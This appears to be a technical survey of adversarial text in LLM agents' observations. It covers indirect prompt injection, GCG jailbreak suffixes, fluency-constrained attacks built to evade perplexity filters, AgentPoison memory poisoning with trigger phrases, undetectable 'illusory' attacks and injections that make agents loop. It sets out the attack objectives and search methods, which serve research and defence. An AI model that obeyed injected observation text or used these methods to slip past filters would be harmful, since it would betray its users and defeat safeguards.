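# Adversarial text in the observations of LLM agents: plausibility, disruption and defence

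## Agents, observations, and how perplexity and entropy are computed

A large language model (LLM) produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time by assigning a probability to every possible next token. An LLM agent is an LLM that works on a task by repeatedly reasoning, acting through tools such as a search engine or an email account, and reading what the tools return. Web pages, product reviews, emails and shared files enter the agent's context as observations, meaning text that neither the user nor the developer supplied. Strangers write much of this text, and an attacker who can write some of it can insert an injection, a passage meant to change what the agent does.

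The attacker wants the passage to work, and usually also wants it to look ordinary, so that neither a filter nor a person reading the logs notices it. Since 2023 researchers have been asking whether ordinary-looking text makes a weaker attack. In their arguments, they mostly use perplexity to measure how ordinary a text is and entropy to measure how unsure the agent becomes after reading it. Both take only a line of arithmetic to compute, but it is less clear how well they measure these properties.

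### The agent loop

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced the form of the agent loop that most later work assumes, in which the model alternates between thoughts, actions and observations. A thought is text that the model writes for its own later use, and it changes nothing outside the context. An action is a call to a tool, and an observation is what the tool returns. At step t the agent chooses action aₜ with probability π(aₜ | cₜ), where the context cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ) holds all the observations and actions so far, with the thoughts in between. An observation from step 2 is therefore still in the input at step 20, unless the surrounding software has shortened the history.

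Suppose a user asks whether a certain dentist has good reviews on a health app. The agent first writes a thought that it needs the reviews. It calls the app's review tool with the dentist's identifier and receives a short record containing the reviewer's name, a rating, and the text of the review. It then writes a thought that weighs the opinions, and answers the user. *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) includes a test case based on this task, in which the review text contains only a request to schedule an appointment. The attack succeeds if the agent's next action is to call the booking tool, which makes an appointment the user never asked for.

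A review can do this because of how the software hands text to the model. In OpenAI's coding agent, as Bolin (2026) describes in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, the software runs the tool call, appends the output to the existing prompt, converts the whole prompt into a sequence of integers that index into the model's vocabulary, and queries the model again. That one sequence contains the developer's instructions, the user's request and the tool's output, and the model only predicts the next token from the tokens so far. A programmer can avoid this problem in a database by passing it a value in a way that guarantees the database will never run the value as a command. LLMs have no equivalent guarantee, according to David C in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

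Developers mark up the sequence with role tags, which label text as the user's or a tool's, for example, and train models to give tool output no authority. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how much the tags matter. They wrapped identical web text in different tags and trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activations, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tags. They then applied the classifiers to a conversation with the open model gpt-oss-20b and found that style influenced the scores more than the tags did. Passages of the model's own reasoning scored 85% as "reasoning" under the correct tags, 83% with all tags removed, and 85% with the entire conversation inside user tags. In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion of roles was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

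If that account is right, the attacker faces a trade-off. An injection written like a user's command carries some of the user's authority, but it stands out among a dentist's reviews. The attacker can make it blend in by writing it like a review, but it then loses that authority.

### What the attacker controls

Prompt injection originally meant a user trying to override the developer's instructions to a model. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker plants text where the model is likely to retrieve it instead of prompting the model directly. The text can be on a web page, in a code repository or in an email to the victim. Microsoft's Bing Chat could read whatever page a user had open, so the team hid instructions in page comments that the browser did not display. The model followed them, often for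 the rest of the conversation.

Most later work uses a threat model close to the one formalised in *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026). The attacker chooses a string and its position inside a tool's output, but does not control the user's request, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the model's weights or how the software samples the model's output. An attacker who cannot change the weights may still be able to see them. *RAISED* assumes a black-box attacker, who can observe only behaviour, whereas several attacks on open models are white-box and use the weights or gradients to search for effective text. *RAISED* also assumes a static attacker, who fixes the string in advance. An adaptive attacker revises it in response to the defence or the agent's behaviour.

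Ignoring every instruction in an observation is not a usable defence, because legitimate observations contain instructions too. Dhouib and colleagues give the example of a message asking the reader to confirm a change with a code from their inbox. An agent that refuses to follow that instruction cannot finish its task.

### Hijacking and disruption

An attacker may want to hijack an agent, making it carry out a task the attacker chose, such as the booking, or to disrupt it, making it fail, stall or waste effort on its own task. An attacker who wants disruption need not care what the agent does instead. Greshake and colleagues already described attacks on availability, which could make a model useless, block one of its functions, slow it down or quietly corrupt its search queries. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025) lists token floods, endless loops, premature termination and malformed output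 under denial of service, separately from tool misuse.

Disruption can also occur without an attacker. Yao and colleagues examined a sample of their agent's failures on questions that required several searches, and attributed 23% to searches that returned nothing useful, after which the model had trouble recovering. In some runs, the model also kept repeating the same thoughts and actions. To measure an attack's effect, researchers therefore have to subtract the failures that would have occurred without it.

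Two test beds recur in this literature. InjecAgent combines 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions into 1,054 cases. Each case starts when the poisoned observation arrives and tests what the agent does next. AgentDojo (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) runs the whole task. It simulates an office workspace, a Slack team, a travel agency and a bank, and its first version had 97 user tasks and 629 security cases. Short programs check the final state of the simulated accounts to determine whether the user's task and the attacker's task were completed. The designers avoided using an LLM as judge because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), AgentDojo also runs the attacker's tasks on their own, as if a user had requested them, to check that an agent can do them.

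The early success rates on both are history by now. An agent based on GPT-4 followed the basic InjecAgent injections in 24% of cases. On DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a much newer model, *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that AgentDojo's static attack stays below 10% with no defence in place. The definitions have aged better. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked runs in which the attacker's stated goal is met. Utility under attack is the share in which the agent still completes the user's task, and Debenedetti and colleagues read it as a measure of robustness to denial of service. Neither covers cost, so disruption needs a count of extra steps or tokens as well. In the dentist task, with a booking as the attacker's goal, five possible runs would score like this:

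| What the agent does | Adds to ASR | Adds to utility under attack | Extra tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers and books nothing | no | yes | 0 |
| Books the appointment, then answers | yes | yes | 1 |
| Books the appointment and never answers | yes | no | 1 |
| Reloads the reviews until it runs out of steps | no | no | many |
| Answers after thirty needless calls | no | yes | 30 |

(AgentDojo's written definition is stricter about the second run, since it requires the user's task to succeed without side effects from the attack.)

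The last run in the table resembles a published attack. *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026) describes a malicious tool server that steers agents into calling the same tool repeatedly and writing long outputs at each call, while they still complete the user's task. The attack doesn't lower utility or raise ASR for a hijacking goal, so it shows up only in the cost of the run.

Published ASR figures also depend on what they count. Debenedetti and colleagues sometimes report the complement of utility under attack as an "untargeted" success rate. The models they tested in 2024 solved fewer than 66% of the tasks with no attack, so much of that rate is unrelated to the attacker. InjecAgent's headline figure leaves out runs with invalid output, which includes broken formatting, redundant repeats of the user's tool call and answers without substance. One would expect such output from a disrupted agent. If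 an injection hijacked 20 runs in 100 and derailed another 50 into invalid output, the headline ASR would be 40%, or 20 of the 50 valid runs.

A low ASR can also mean that the agent never reached the injection. Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, placed injections at different points in 20 short tasks for GPT-4o-mini. The attack succeeded in 12 runs when the injection was in the first tool result and in only 4 when it was in the second. But 13 of the 20 runs with the later injection ended before reaching it, so the lower count does not show greater resistance. Among runs that reached the injection, the agent complied in 12 of 18 for the first position and 4 of 7 for the second. These samples are tiny, but the same caution applies to larger ones. Dhouib and colleagues make the related point about defences that an agent also achieves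 a low ASR if it stops calling tools or gives up early.

Partial success is another source of disagreement. *Render Before Reading* (2026) reports both a strict rate, which requires the agent to complete the attacker's goal with the right arguments, and a relaxed rate, which also counts botched attempts. The difference can be large. *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) cites tests in which attackers fully achieved their own goal in at most 16% of cases, but simple injections diverted web agents from the user's goal in up to 86%, which might be enough for an attacker who wanted only disruption.

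### Surprisal and perplexity

The surprisal of a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that a model gave it, measured in nats. A token with probability 1 has a surprisal of 0 nats, one with probability 0.5 has 0.69, and one with probability 0.25 has 1.39.

Perplexity is the exponential of the mean surprisal per token. If a model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the mean surprisal is (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.69 + 1.39) / 4 = 1.04 nats, and the perplexity is e^1.04 = 2.83. This is equivalent to an even choice among about 2.83 tokens at each position. Perplexity is low for predictable prose and very high for random characters, so the filters of 2023 used it to catch attack strings that looked like gibberish.

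Because perplexity is based on an average over tokens, a few strange tokens may barely raise it in a long text. For example, adding one token of probability 0.001, with a surprisal of 6.9 nats, to 99 others that average 1.04 nats raises the perplexity of the whole only from 2.83 to 3.00. Perplexity also depends on the scoring model and its context, so the same sentence can score quite differently by itself than when the model is first given the page around it.

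### Fluent text in the wrong place

Perplexity is best at measuring fluency, the degree to which a text reads like ordinary language whatever its context. Plausibility is broader, and means how well the text fits what one would expect at that place in that task. For example, the request in the dentist's reviews is a polite sentence asking to schedule an appointment. It is fluent English, and almost any language model would give it a low perplexity on its own. But it makes no sense as a customer's review, because reviews tell other patients about a dentist and don't ask the reader to book an appointment.

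Scoring the sentence conditional on the text before it helps, since a model should assign a higher probability to an opinion that follows a reviewer's name and a four-star rating. But plausible text can still have high surprisal in context. For example, readers expect a six-digit code in an honest login email, but the digits are random, so each has a probability of about 0.1 and a surprisal of about 2.30 nats, which gives the code a perplexity of about 10 per digit.

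Judging plausibility requires knowledge of the task and the people involved, and even then it is hard. Pinjari and Saint-Germain's collection of agent runs includes 1,500 "hard negatives", which are honest runs whose content resembles an attack. The LLM they used to screen the data misclassified these runs.

An experiment by Debenedetti and colleagues suggests that an injection's fit with its context can affect its success even when its fluency hardly changes. Their standard injection addressed the agent by the model's name and claimed to come from the user, whom it also named. Against GPT-4o, it succeeded in 47.7% of cases with both names right and in 45.8% with neutral wording in place of names. The rate fell to 23.2% with the wrong user's name and 23.7% with the wrong model's name, although swapping one common name for another barely changes a sentence's fluency. The more plausible text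 was the stronger attack here, but both versions were overt commands and neither would have passed for ordinary tool output.

### Token entropy and action entropy

Entropy describes how spread out the next-token probabilities are before a token appears, whereas surprisal describes the token that did appear. For a next-token distribution p, the token entropy is H = −Σ p ln p, which is the expected surprisal of a token drawn from p. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, averages token entropy over all the tokens of a response to get a single figure for the model's uncertainty.

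For an agent, that average can mislead because much of it reflects wording. A model may split its probability between two ways to begin a thought when both lead to the same tool call. Action entropy instead applies the same formula to the agent's permitted next actions. Some test environments list these actions. In *mini-psych-agent* (Cao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), agents perform psychological tasks in which the software defines the valid decisions at each step and executes only those. With such a list, one can take the model's token probabilities for the valid actions and rescale them to sum to one. This discards the probability of invalid output, which could be the part that matters in a study of disruption. For example, if two valid actions have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, they become 0.8 and 0.2, and the 0.5 on invalid output is dropped.

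Suppose the agent in the dentist task has four permitted actions: fetch more reviews, open the dentist's profile, answer the user, or book an appointment. If it assigns probability 0.97 to answering and 0.01 to each of the others, the action entropy is 0.17 nats. If it assigns 0.25 to each action, the entropy is 1.39 nats, the maximum for four actions. *Selective Critique for Cost-Aware LLM Agents in Long-Horizon Decision Making* (2026) divides the entropy by that maximum to make steps with different numbers of options comparable, which gives 0.12 and 1 here. *Last Step Matters* (2026) also allows the exponential of the entropy, 1.18 and 4 in this example, and calls it perplexity, though it describes the agent's choice of action and not the text the agent has read.

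All of these need token probabilities, which the makers of closed models often do not expose. *Last Step Matters* uses only open-weight models for that reason. The alternative is to run the agent several times and count how often it makes the same choice from the same state, as *GraphACM* (2026) does with ten runs per task. The chance that two independent runs make the same choice is the sum of the squared probabilities of the choices, about 0.94 for the confident agent above and 0.25 for the undecided one.

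If an injection moves the 0.97 from answering the user to booking the appointment, the entropy is still 0.17 nats, because the four probabilities are the same and the formula ignores which action has which. *Selective Critique* uses entropy to derive an upper bound of 1 − e^(−H) on the chance that the top action is wrong. The bound is 15% here, and the exact figure is 3%. But the derivation assumes that the agent's probabilities are its chances of being right, and the injection breaks that assumption. The exact calculation would still give the hijacked agent a 3% chance of error, although its preferred action is certainly wrong.

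Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that a low-entropy step can be confidently wrong and a high-entropy step can be safe. For example, an agent that is undecided about which of two useful reviews to open first has high entropy, but either choice is safe. Disruption also doesn't have to raise entropy. An agent caught in a loop may put nearly all its probability on reloading the same page at every step, which would make its action entropy as low as that of an agent about to give the right answer.

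## 2023–2024: Perplexity filters and the first fluent attacks

Researchers first studied the trade-off between fluency and effect in jailbreaks of chatbots. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who searches for a prompt that gets the model to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. The same search methods apply to injections, because finding a string that makes a model start a harmful answer is much like finding one that makes an agent call a particular tool.

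### Greedy coordinate gradient

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, automated the search with a method called greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). It appends a suffix of 20 tokens to a harmful request and keeps changing the suffix until the model is likely to begin its answer by agreeing and restating the request. If x is the whole prompt and y* is that target opening, the loss is

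L(x) = −log p(y* | x),

or the total surprisal of the opening. GCG does not specify the rest of the answer, because a model that has started to comply will probably continue.

An optimiser can change a pixel slightly but must replace a token with another token, so GCG uses gradients to decide which replacements to try. It represents each suffix token as a vector with one entry per vocabulary item, 1 for the token present and 0 for all others, and takes the gradient of the loss with respect to that vector. The gradient estimates how the loss would change if any other token took that position. GCG keeps the 256 most promising replacements at each of the 20 positions, giving 5,120 possible swaps. Because the estimates are only linear approximations, it runs the model on 512 randomly chosen swaps and keeps the one with the lowest loss. It repeats this 500 times.

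The loss depends only on the model's answer, so the optimisation does not favour suffixes that read like language. At any point in a sentence, only a few of the vocabulary's tens of thousands of tokens would continue it sensibly, and a token swapped in for its effect on the answer will rarely be one of them. After 500 steps the suffix is a jumble of word fragments, punctuation and code.

On the open model Vicuna-7B, GCG produced the harmful behaviour in 99 of 100 cases. Suffixes optimised on open models also worked on closed ones. At least one of several suffixes succeeded for 86.6% of 388 requests on GPT-3.5, 46.9% on GPT-4 and 2.1% on Claude 2. But a year later, *Kov* (Moss, 2024) tested GCG and an extension of it on a newer version of GPT-4, and both failed on all five requests.

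### Filtering by perplexity

In 2023, Gabriel Alon and Michael Kamfonas proposed countering these attacks by measuring the perplexity of each prompt and rejecting those that score too high. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues tested two versions of this filter in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023). One rejects a prompt if its mean surprisal exceeds a threshold. The other splits the prompt into windows of 10 tokens and rejects it if any window exceeds the threshold. They set the threshold at the highest value found in AdvBench, the set of harmful requests from the GCG paper, so that these requests would always pass when they had no suffix.

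The window matters more for agents than for chatbots, because an agent's observations can be so long that a short attack string barely changes the average. Suppose a web page has 1,000 tokens, of which 20 are an attack string averaging 9 nats per token and the rest average 3. The page's perplexity is 22.6 instead of 20.1, but a 10-token window inside the string has a perplexity of about 8,100.

Across five open models, at most 1% of the prompts attacked with GCG passed the whole-prompt filter, and none passed the windowed one. But the filters also flagged ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval, a benchmark of chatbot requests. The whole-prompt filter flagged 6.3% of them on average and the windowed filter 8.9%, with rates ranging from 2.5% to 16% depending on the model that computed the perplexity. Jain and colleagues considered it untenable to drop about one legitimate request in ten, and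 suggested passing flagged prompts to a further defence instead.

A single typo can sharply raise the perplexity of harmless text. In *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), the sentence "This film is good" has a perplexity of 137 under the small model GPT-2. Doubling the final letter raises it to 1,045, while changing "good" to "bad", which reverses the meaning, raises it only to 237. An agent's observations are full of typos, order numbers and web addresses, so a perplexity filter may flag harmless ones. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that a perplexity filter tested by Google's team worked very well on gibberish but poorly on readable attacks. The team also expected false alarms on code, URLs and mathematics.

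The filter's designer must also choose a scoring model. According to the survey *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024), attackers usually compute perplexity with the model they are attacking, while defenders more often use one strong model for all prompts. An attacker may therefore optimise against a different perplexity score from the one the filter checks. Later detectors, including the three in *LatentBreak* (2025), vary the scoring model and the choice between averaging and windowing.

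### Adding a fluency penalty to the attack

An attacker who knows about the filter can include perplexity in the loss. Attacks on text classifiers already did something similar. Fang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling Adversarial Attack on Pre-trained Language Models as Sequential Decision Making*, trained an attacker to swap words for synonyms, with a reward for misleading the classifier and penalties for losing fluency or changing the meaning. Such an attacker starts from a fluent sentence and needs to change only a few words, whereas GCG has to build a string from nothing.

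Jain and colleagues ran GCG with the combined loss (1 − α)·L_target + α·L_ppl, where L_ppl penalises high perplexity, and tried values of α from 0 to 1. As α rose, the success rate soon fell below that of the harmful requests with no suffix. At α = 0.1, the largest value before the attack stopped working, nearly all the prompts passed the whole-prompt filter but only about 20% passed the windowed one. Shortening the suffix from 20 tokens to 10 raised the success rate at this weight from 32% to 52%, while 5-token suffixes reached 34%. Of the 10-token attacks, 32% passed the windowed filter. The team concluded that the optimisers of the time could not achieve low perplexity and a jailbreak together.

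Moss used nearly the same loss a year later under the name naturalistic GCG:

L(x₁…xₙ) = −log p(y* | x₁…xₙ) + λ · [ −(1/(n−1)) · Σᵢ₌₂ⁿ log p(xᵢ | x₁…xᵢ₋₁) ]

The first term is GCG's loss, and the bracket is the prompt's log-perplexity, or mean surprisal per token. The weight λ sets how much the second term counts relative to the first, and setting it to 0 gives ordinary GCG. A change that lowers the mean surprisal by 1 nat divides the perplexity by about 2.7, and it lowers the combined loss as long as the target opening loses less than λ nats of log probability. With λ = 2, for example, the opening could become up to e² ≈ 7.4 times less likely. Dividing Jain and colleagues' loss by 1 − α gives the same form with λ = α/(1 − α), so their limit of α = 0.1 corresponds to a λ of about 0.11 if both teams scaled the terms alike.

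The bracket averages over the whole prompt, including text the attacker doesn't change. Making one suffix token 1 nat more predictable therefore lowers the loss by only λ/(n − 1), apart from any effect on later tokens. That is λ/29 in a 30-token prompt and λ/1,999 in a 2,000-token web page. An attacker using this formula on a long observation would need a much larger λ or would have to average over only the injected tokens.

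*Kov* adds a tree search that looks several swaps ahead and uses feedback from the closed model under attack. Its suffixes had a mean log-perplexity of 12.9, against 14.3 for GCG, which is about a fourfold drop in perplexity. Even these "naturalistic" suffixes scored worse than the 10.4 nats per token that any text would get from a model that considered all 32,000 tokens in Vicuna's vocabulary equally likely. Moss wanted the perplexity term to make suffixes easier to interpret, but the published ones are still mixtures of words and stray symbols.

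The results also don't show how much the penalty weakened the attack. *Kov* jailbroke GPT-3.5 on all five requests and GCG on four, but three of the requests worked without any attack. The tree search and the feedback could easily account for the one-request difference between *Kov* and GCG.

### Making fluency a hard limit

A penalty lets the attacker buy effect with perplexity, and the result may still fail the filter. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, set a limit instead: a string that exceeds it does not count as an attack. They measured perplexity with a bigram model, which estimates the probability of a token from the single token before it, by counting pairs in a corpus of a trillion tokens:

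P(w | v) = count(v, w) / count(v)

The team added 1 to every token-pair count so that unseen pairs would not have zero probability. A prompt passes if every window of 8 tokens has a bigram perplexity below 38,276, a threshold that 99.9% of the ordinary text in their validation data meets. The score comes from a table lookup, is the same whichever LLM is under attack, and can be traced to the pairs that raised it.

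The team then adapted five attacks to the limit. GCG sampled only from swaps that passed, a simple rule that worked better than the several alternatives they tried. PRS, a random search that places the request and an optimised suffix inside a fixed template, accepted a swap only if it passed and lowered the loss. The other three attacks, which are already designed to produce fluent text, discarded candidates that failed. The table gives ASR on 300 harmful requests with a safety-oriented system prompt.

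| Attack | Ten-model average, no limit | Ten-model average, with limit | Llama2-7b, no limit | Llama2-7b, with limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | 89% | 82% | 82% | 63% |
| GCG | 28% | 24% | 36% | 24% |
| AutoDAN (prompts evolved with an LLM's help) | 22% | 19% | 1% | 0% |
| PAIR (an LLM rewrites the request) | 13% | 13% | 4% | 2% |
| BEAST (beam search) | 10% | 10% | 3% | 5% |

The filter reduced the success rates of PRS and GCG to almost zero when the attacks were not adapted to it. The adapted versions lost only a few percentage points on average and still did better than the attacks designed to be fluent. Boreiko and colleagues concluded that discrete optimisation beats fluent generation even under a perplexity filter. Most of the evidence for this comes from PRS, whose template contributes to its success along with its suffix. The adapted GCG leads AutoDAN by only five points on average,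 and AutoDAN beats it on some models, including Gemma2-2b (50% to 30%).

The limit is also lenient. A perplexity of 38,276 is higher than the 32,000 that a model would give if it guessed uniformly from Llama 2's vocabulary. The limit therefore bars clusters of very rare pairs, but a meaningless chain of common pairs can pass. When the team tightened the threshold until only 95% of ordinary text passed, PRS struggled to exceed 25% on Llama2-7b. In these experiments, how much the fluency requirement reduced attack success depended mostly on how strict the filter was.

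Even the lenient threshold causes false alarms outside English. It rejected 0.3% of the requests in English, but 29% of them when translated into German, 38% in French and 69% in Finnish.

Boreiko and colleagues also tested their attack against the filters of 2023. On 50 requests to Llama2-7b, PRS succeeded 90% of the time with no filter and 62% of the time against the windowed filter of Jain and colleagues. The same prompts all passed the whole-prompt filter of Alon and Kamfonas. The attack needed about seven times as much computation as with no filter, so they argue that early failures to evade these filters reflected the attackers' computing budgets and gave a false sense of security. The comparison isn't quite fair to Jain and colleagues, though, because Boreiko and colleagues set the thresholds to flag 0.1% of honest prompts, while the original thresholds flagged 6% to 9%.

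### AgentPoison

By 2024 many LLM applications looked up documents or past examples before acting, a design called retrieval-augmented generation. An attacker could now work through the stored text. *PoisonedRAG* (2024) planted passages in a knowledge base so that a system would retrieve them and give a wrong answer. Perplexity could not separate these passages from clean ones without many false alarms, which the paper attributes to GPT-4 having written most of the planted text. (It names cl100k_base as the scoring model, which is a tokenizer and assigns no probabilities, so it is unclear what produced the scores.)

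AgentPoison, the work of Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024), applied the idea to agents and made fluency part of the objective. The attacker adds a few false examples to the agent's memory, each containing a short trigger phrase and a harmful action. When a user's query contains the trigger, the agent retrieves the false examples and imitates them. The attacker looks for a trigger x that solves

minimise L_uni(x) + λ·L_cpt(x), subject to L_tar(x) ≤ η_tar and L_coh(x) ≤ η_coh.

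Both terms of the objective concern the retriever, which represents each query as a point in space and returns the stored examples nearest to it. L_uni falls as queries with the trigger move away from ordinary queries, and L_cpt falls as they move closer to one another. L_tar is lower when the agent is more likely to take the harmful action. The coherence loss L_coh is the mean surprisal of the whole query, trigger included, under GPT-2. (The weight λ here has nothing to do with fluency.)

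The formal definition makes coherence a hard limit, but the algorithm treats it more like a preference because a suitable η_coh depends heavily on the data. The search uses gradients to select 500 candidate replacement tokens and samples 100 of them, favouring the more coherent ones. It then applies the condition on the harmful action and keeps the best candidate.

The team tested a driving agent (Agent-Driver), a question-answering agent (ReAct on the StrategyQA dataset) and an agent for health records (EHRAgent). The harmful outcomes were a dangerous departure from the planned route, a wrong or useless answer, and the deletion of patient data. Removing the coherence loss shows what it cost in the experiments with GPT-3.5:

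| Agent | Trigger length | Perplexity without → with coherence loss | End-to-end ASR without → with coherence loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Driver | 6 tokens | 36.6 → 14.8 | 57.7% → 56.8% |
| ReAct on StrategyQA | 5 tokens | 81.8 → 76.6 | 52.8% → 58.6% |
| EHRAgent | 2 tokens | 955.4 → 505.0 | 70.5% → 58.3% |

Making the trigger coherent barely reduced ASR on the driving agent. ASR rose by 6 points on StrategyQA and fell by 12 on the health records, but the test sets had 229 and 100 items, so chance could explain either change. The small effect may partly be because the trigger only has to be distinctive enough for retrieval. The false examples then change the agent's behaviour, whereas a GCG suffix has to do that alone.

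Under a perplexity filter, AgentPoison still succeeded in 47.2% of cases on the driving agent and 61.2% on StrategyQA, compared with 4.6% and 24.0% for triggers made with GCG. Chen and colleagues also tested a defence in which an LLM rephrased each query before the agent saw it. AgentPoison's success rates were then 50.0% and 62.0%, probably because retrieval depends more on meaning than on exact wording. Rephrasing cut the success rate to 17.0% on the health-record agent, which the paper's main comparison omits, possibly because that agent's two-word trigger has little meaning to preserve.

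Chen and colleagues plotted the perplexities of triggered and benign queries and found them almost inseparable, while queries with GCG triggers had clearly higher perplexity. This is weaker evidence of stealth than it seems, because the perplexity is measured over the whole query, which dilutes the trigger's effect. The published trigger for the driving agent reads like clumsy safety advice, but those for the other two agents are short runs of unrelated names and nouns, which a person would notice at once. The plots also cover only the user's query, which an attacker who controls only observations cannot edit. They do not cover the false examples, which the agent reads from its environment.

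### An older version of the trade-off

Reinforcement learning had reached a more exact statement of the problem before GCG. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, a paper that Franzmeyer and colleagues later presented at the ICLR conference in 2024, studied agents that control simulated machines, such as a cart balancing a pole. The attacker falsifies the numbers the agent observes. Earlier attacks limited the size of each change, but the falsified readings often broke the physics of the simulation from one step to the next, and a detector could notice. Franzmeyer and colleagues limited detectability itself:

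minimise E[R] over attacks ν, subject to KL(ρ ‖ ρ_ν) ≤ ε

R is the agent's reward, ρ is the distribution of clean (unattacked) sequences of observations and actions, and ρ_ν is the distribution under attack. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log ρ − log ρ_ν over clean sequences. It measures how much evidence a clean sequence gives, on average, that there is no attack. If it is zero, the distributions are identical, and no detector that uses only these sequences can do better than guessing.

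A small example in the paper shows that an attacker does less damage if it must remain undetectable. An environment starts in state A with probability 1/3 and in state B with probability 2/3, and the agent must act according to the state it sees. An unrestricted attacker always reports the wrong state. This reduces the agent's expected reward from 1 to 0, but the agent now sees A two-thirds of the time, which makes the attack detectable over many runs. An undetectable attacker reports the wrong state every time the state is A and half the time when it is B. The agent then sees A in 1/3 of runs, as it would without an attack, and keeps an expected reward of 1/6.

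For larger problems, the team trained the attacker with a penalty on the divergence. Unlike λ in *Kov*, the penalty's weight adjusts automatically, rising while the divergence is above ε and falling while it is below. Because the exact divergence is hard to compute, they used the squared distance between the reading shown and the reading that should have followed from the previous one as the penalty. They also built attacks with ε = 0 by hand, showing the agent a mirror image of the true starting state and then what would have followed from that false start.

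A detector set to raise false alarms in 3% of clean runs caught the strongest conventional attack in 96% to 100% of runs at the larger of two attack budgets. It caught the learned illusory attacks in at most 4%. Measured by lost reward, the illusory attacks did about two-thirds as much damage as the conventional one in two of the four environments, 71% as much in another, and nearly as much in the cart-and-pole task. The damage from the hand-built attacks varied more, and on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, they left the agent with 71% of its normal reward. Ten people who watched videos of two of the tasks marked 34% of clean runs as suspicious, 32% of illusory ones and 81% of conventional ones, though a group this small could miss a modest difference.

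Not all later attacks in this field kept the limit on detectability. *CIVA* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) went back to capping the change in each video frame and smoothed the changes over time. It targeted agents that carry a learned summary of past frames, which dilutes isolated disturbances.

A limit on divergence is stricter than a perplexity filter because it also restricts text that is too predictable. Most filters reject only text with high perplexity, which an attacker can exploit. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026), repeating a malicious passage inside a document brought the document's perplexity below the average for clean ones. Clean documents seldom contain such repetition, so an attack that always used it would have a large divergence. But Franzmeyer and colleagues' attacker could sample clean runs at will and knew the rule that produced each observation from the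 last. An attacker writing a product review or an email has no such rule and has to rely on a language model's prediction of what a genuine one would contain.

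## 2024–2026: Strings optimised against the agent's own reasoning

GCG searches for a string that makes a chatbot open its reply in a particular way. Agents give an attacker more to target, because they write out their reasoning and then act on it, often over many steps. The first attacks on this process were plain instructions telling agents to repeat themselves. Later attacks optimised strings against the reasoning the agent had just written.

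### Malfunction as the goal

Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Agents*, tried to make agents malfunction without asking them for anything obviously harmful. They expected that a bank transfer would face further checks, but that a harmless, useless action might not. One of their attacks tries to make the agent repeat an action until it reaches its step limit. The other hijacks the agent in order to disrupt it, by ordering a harmless but irrelevant action. The attacker has only black-box access and knows a few of the agent's tools.

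To test many agents cheaply, the team used an emulator in which one LLM acts as the agent and another simulates the tools' outputs. It covered 144 test cases and more than 300 tools. The team used the agent's own final judgement to determine whether a task had failed. In the version published in 2025, the team reports that it checked these judgements by hand for all the unattacked runs and about 10% of the attacked ones, and found false positives in 1.3% and 2.1% respectively.

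The team first tried to cause loops by changing the user's instruction. They added either an overt order to ignore the instruction and keep repeating the last action, or a GCG string. They optimised the string on a different model because the attacker could not see the target's weights. They also used SCPN to paraphrase the instruction with different syntax, and VIPER to replace letters with lookalikes. The table gives the share of tasks that failed.

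| Change to the user's instruction | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-4 | Claude-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3% | 9.1% | 10.5% |
| Overt order to repeat | 59.4% | 32.1% | 88.1% |
| GCG string from another model | 15.5% | 13.2% | 20.0% |
| Lookalike letters | 15.1% | 10.1% | 8.2% |
| Paraphrase | 14.2% | 9.3% | 10.2% |

The overt order was readable and by far the most effective. This is weak evidence about how much effectiveness an attack loses by being fluent, because only the order contained an instruction, and the GCG string was used on a model it wasn't optimised for. When GCG text made up more of the prompt, agents based on GPT-3.5-Turbo failed more often. Zhang and colleagues suspected that the amount of illogical text caused these failures, rather than the optimisation. An order to perform an irrelevant action was less effective than the order to loop, raising GPT-3.5-Turbo's failure rate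 only to 26.4%.

The team also tested commands placed in observations, using two working agents they had built, one for Gmail and one for spreadsheet (CSV) files. Neither agent failed without an attack. Commands in the user's instruction made them fail in 75% to 90% of cases. When the command arrived in an email, the command to loop succeeded in 20% of cases and the command to take an irrelevant action in 60%. Neither command ever worked in a spreadsheet, even when the file contained nothing else.

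Zhang and colleagues suggest that the email agent expects to act on what it reads, while the spreadsheet agent attends mostly to numbers. They also think an agent can more easily ignore an order to repeat its previous actions than an order to send an email, which is a normal thing to find in an inbox. If so, plausibility helped the attack. The spreadsheet agent could still pass an order on to another agent. When an attacker controlled the spreadsheet agent and used its output to attack an email agent further down the chain, the email agent failed in 80% of cases with the loop and 75% with the irrelevant action.

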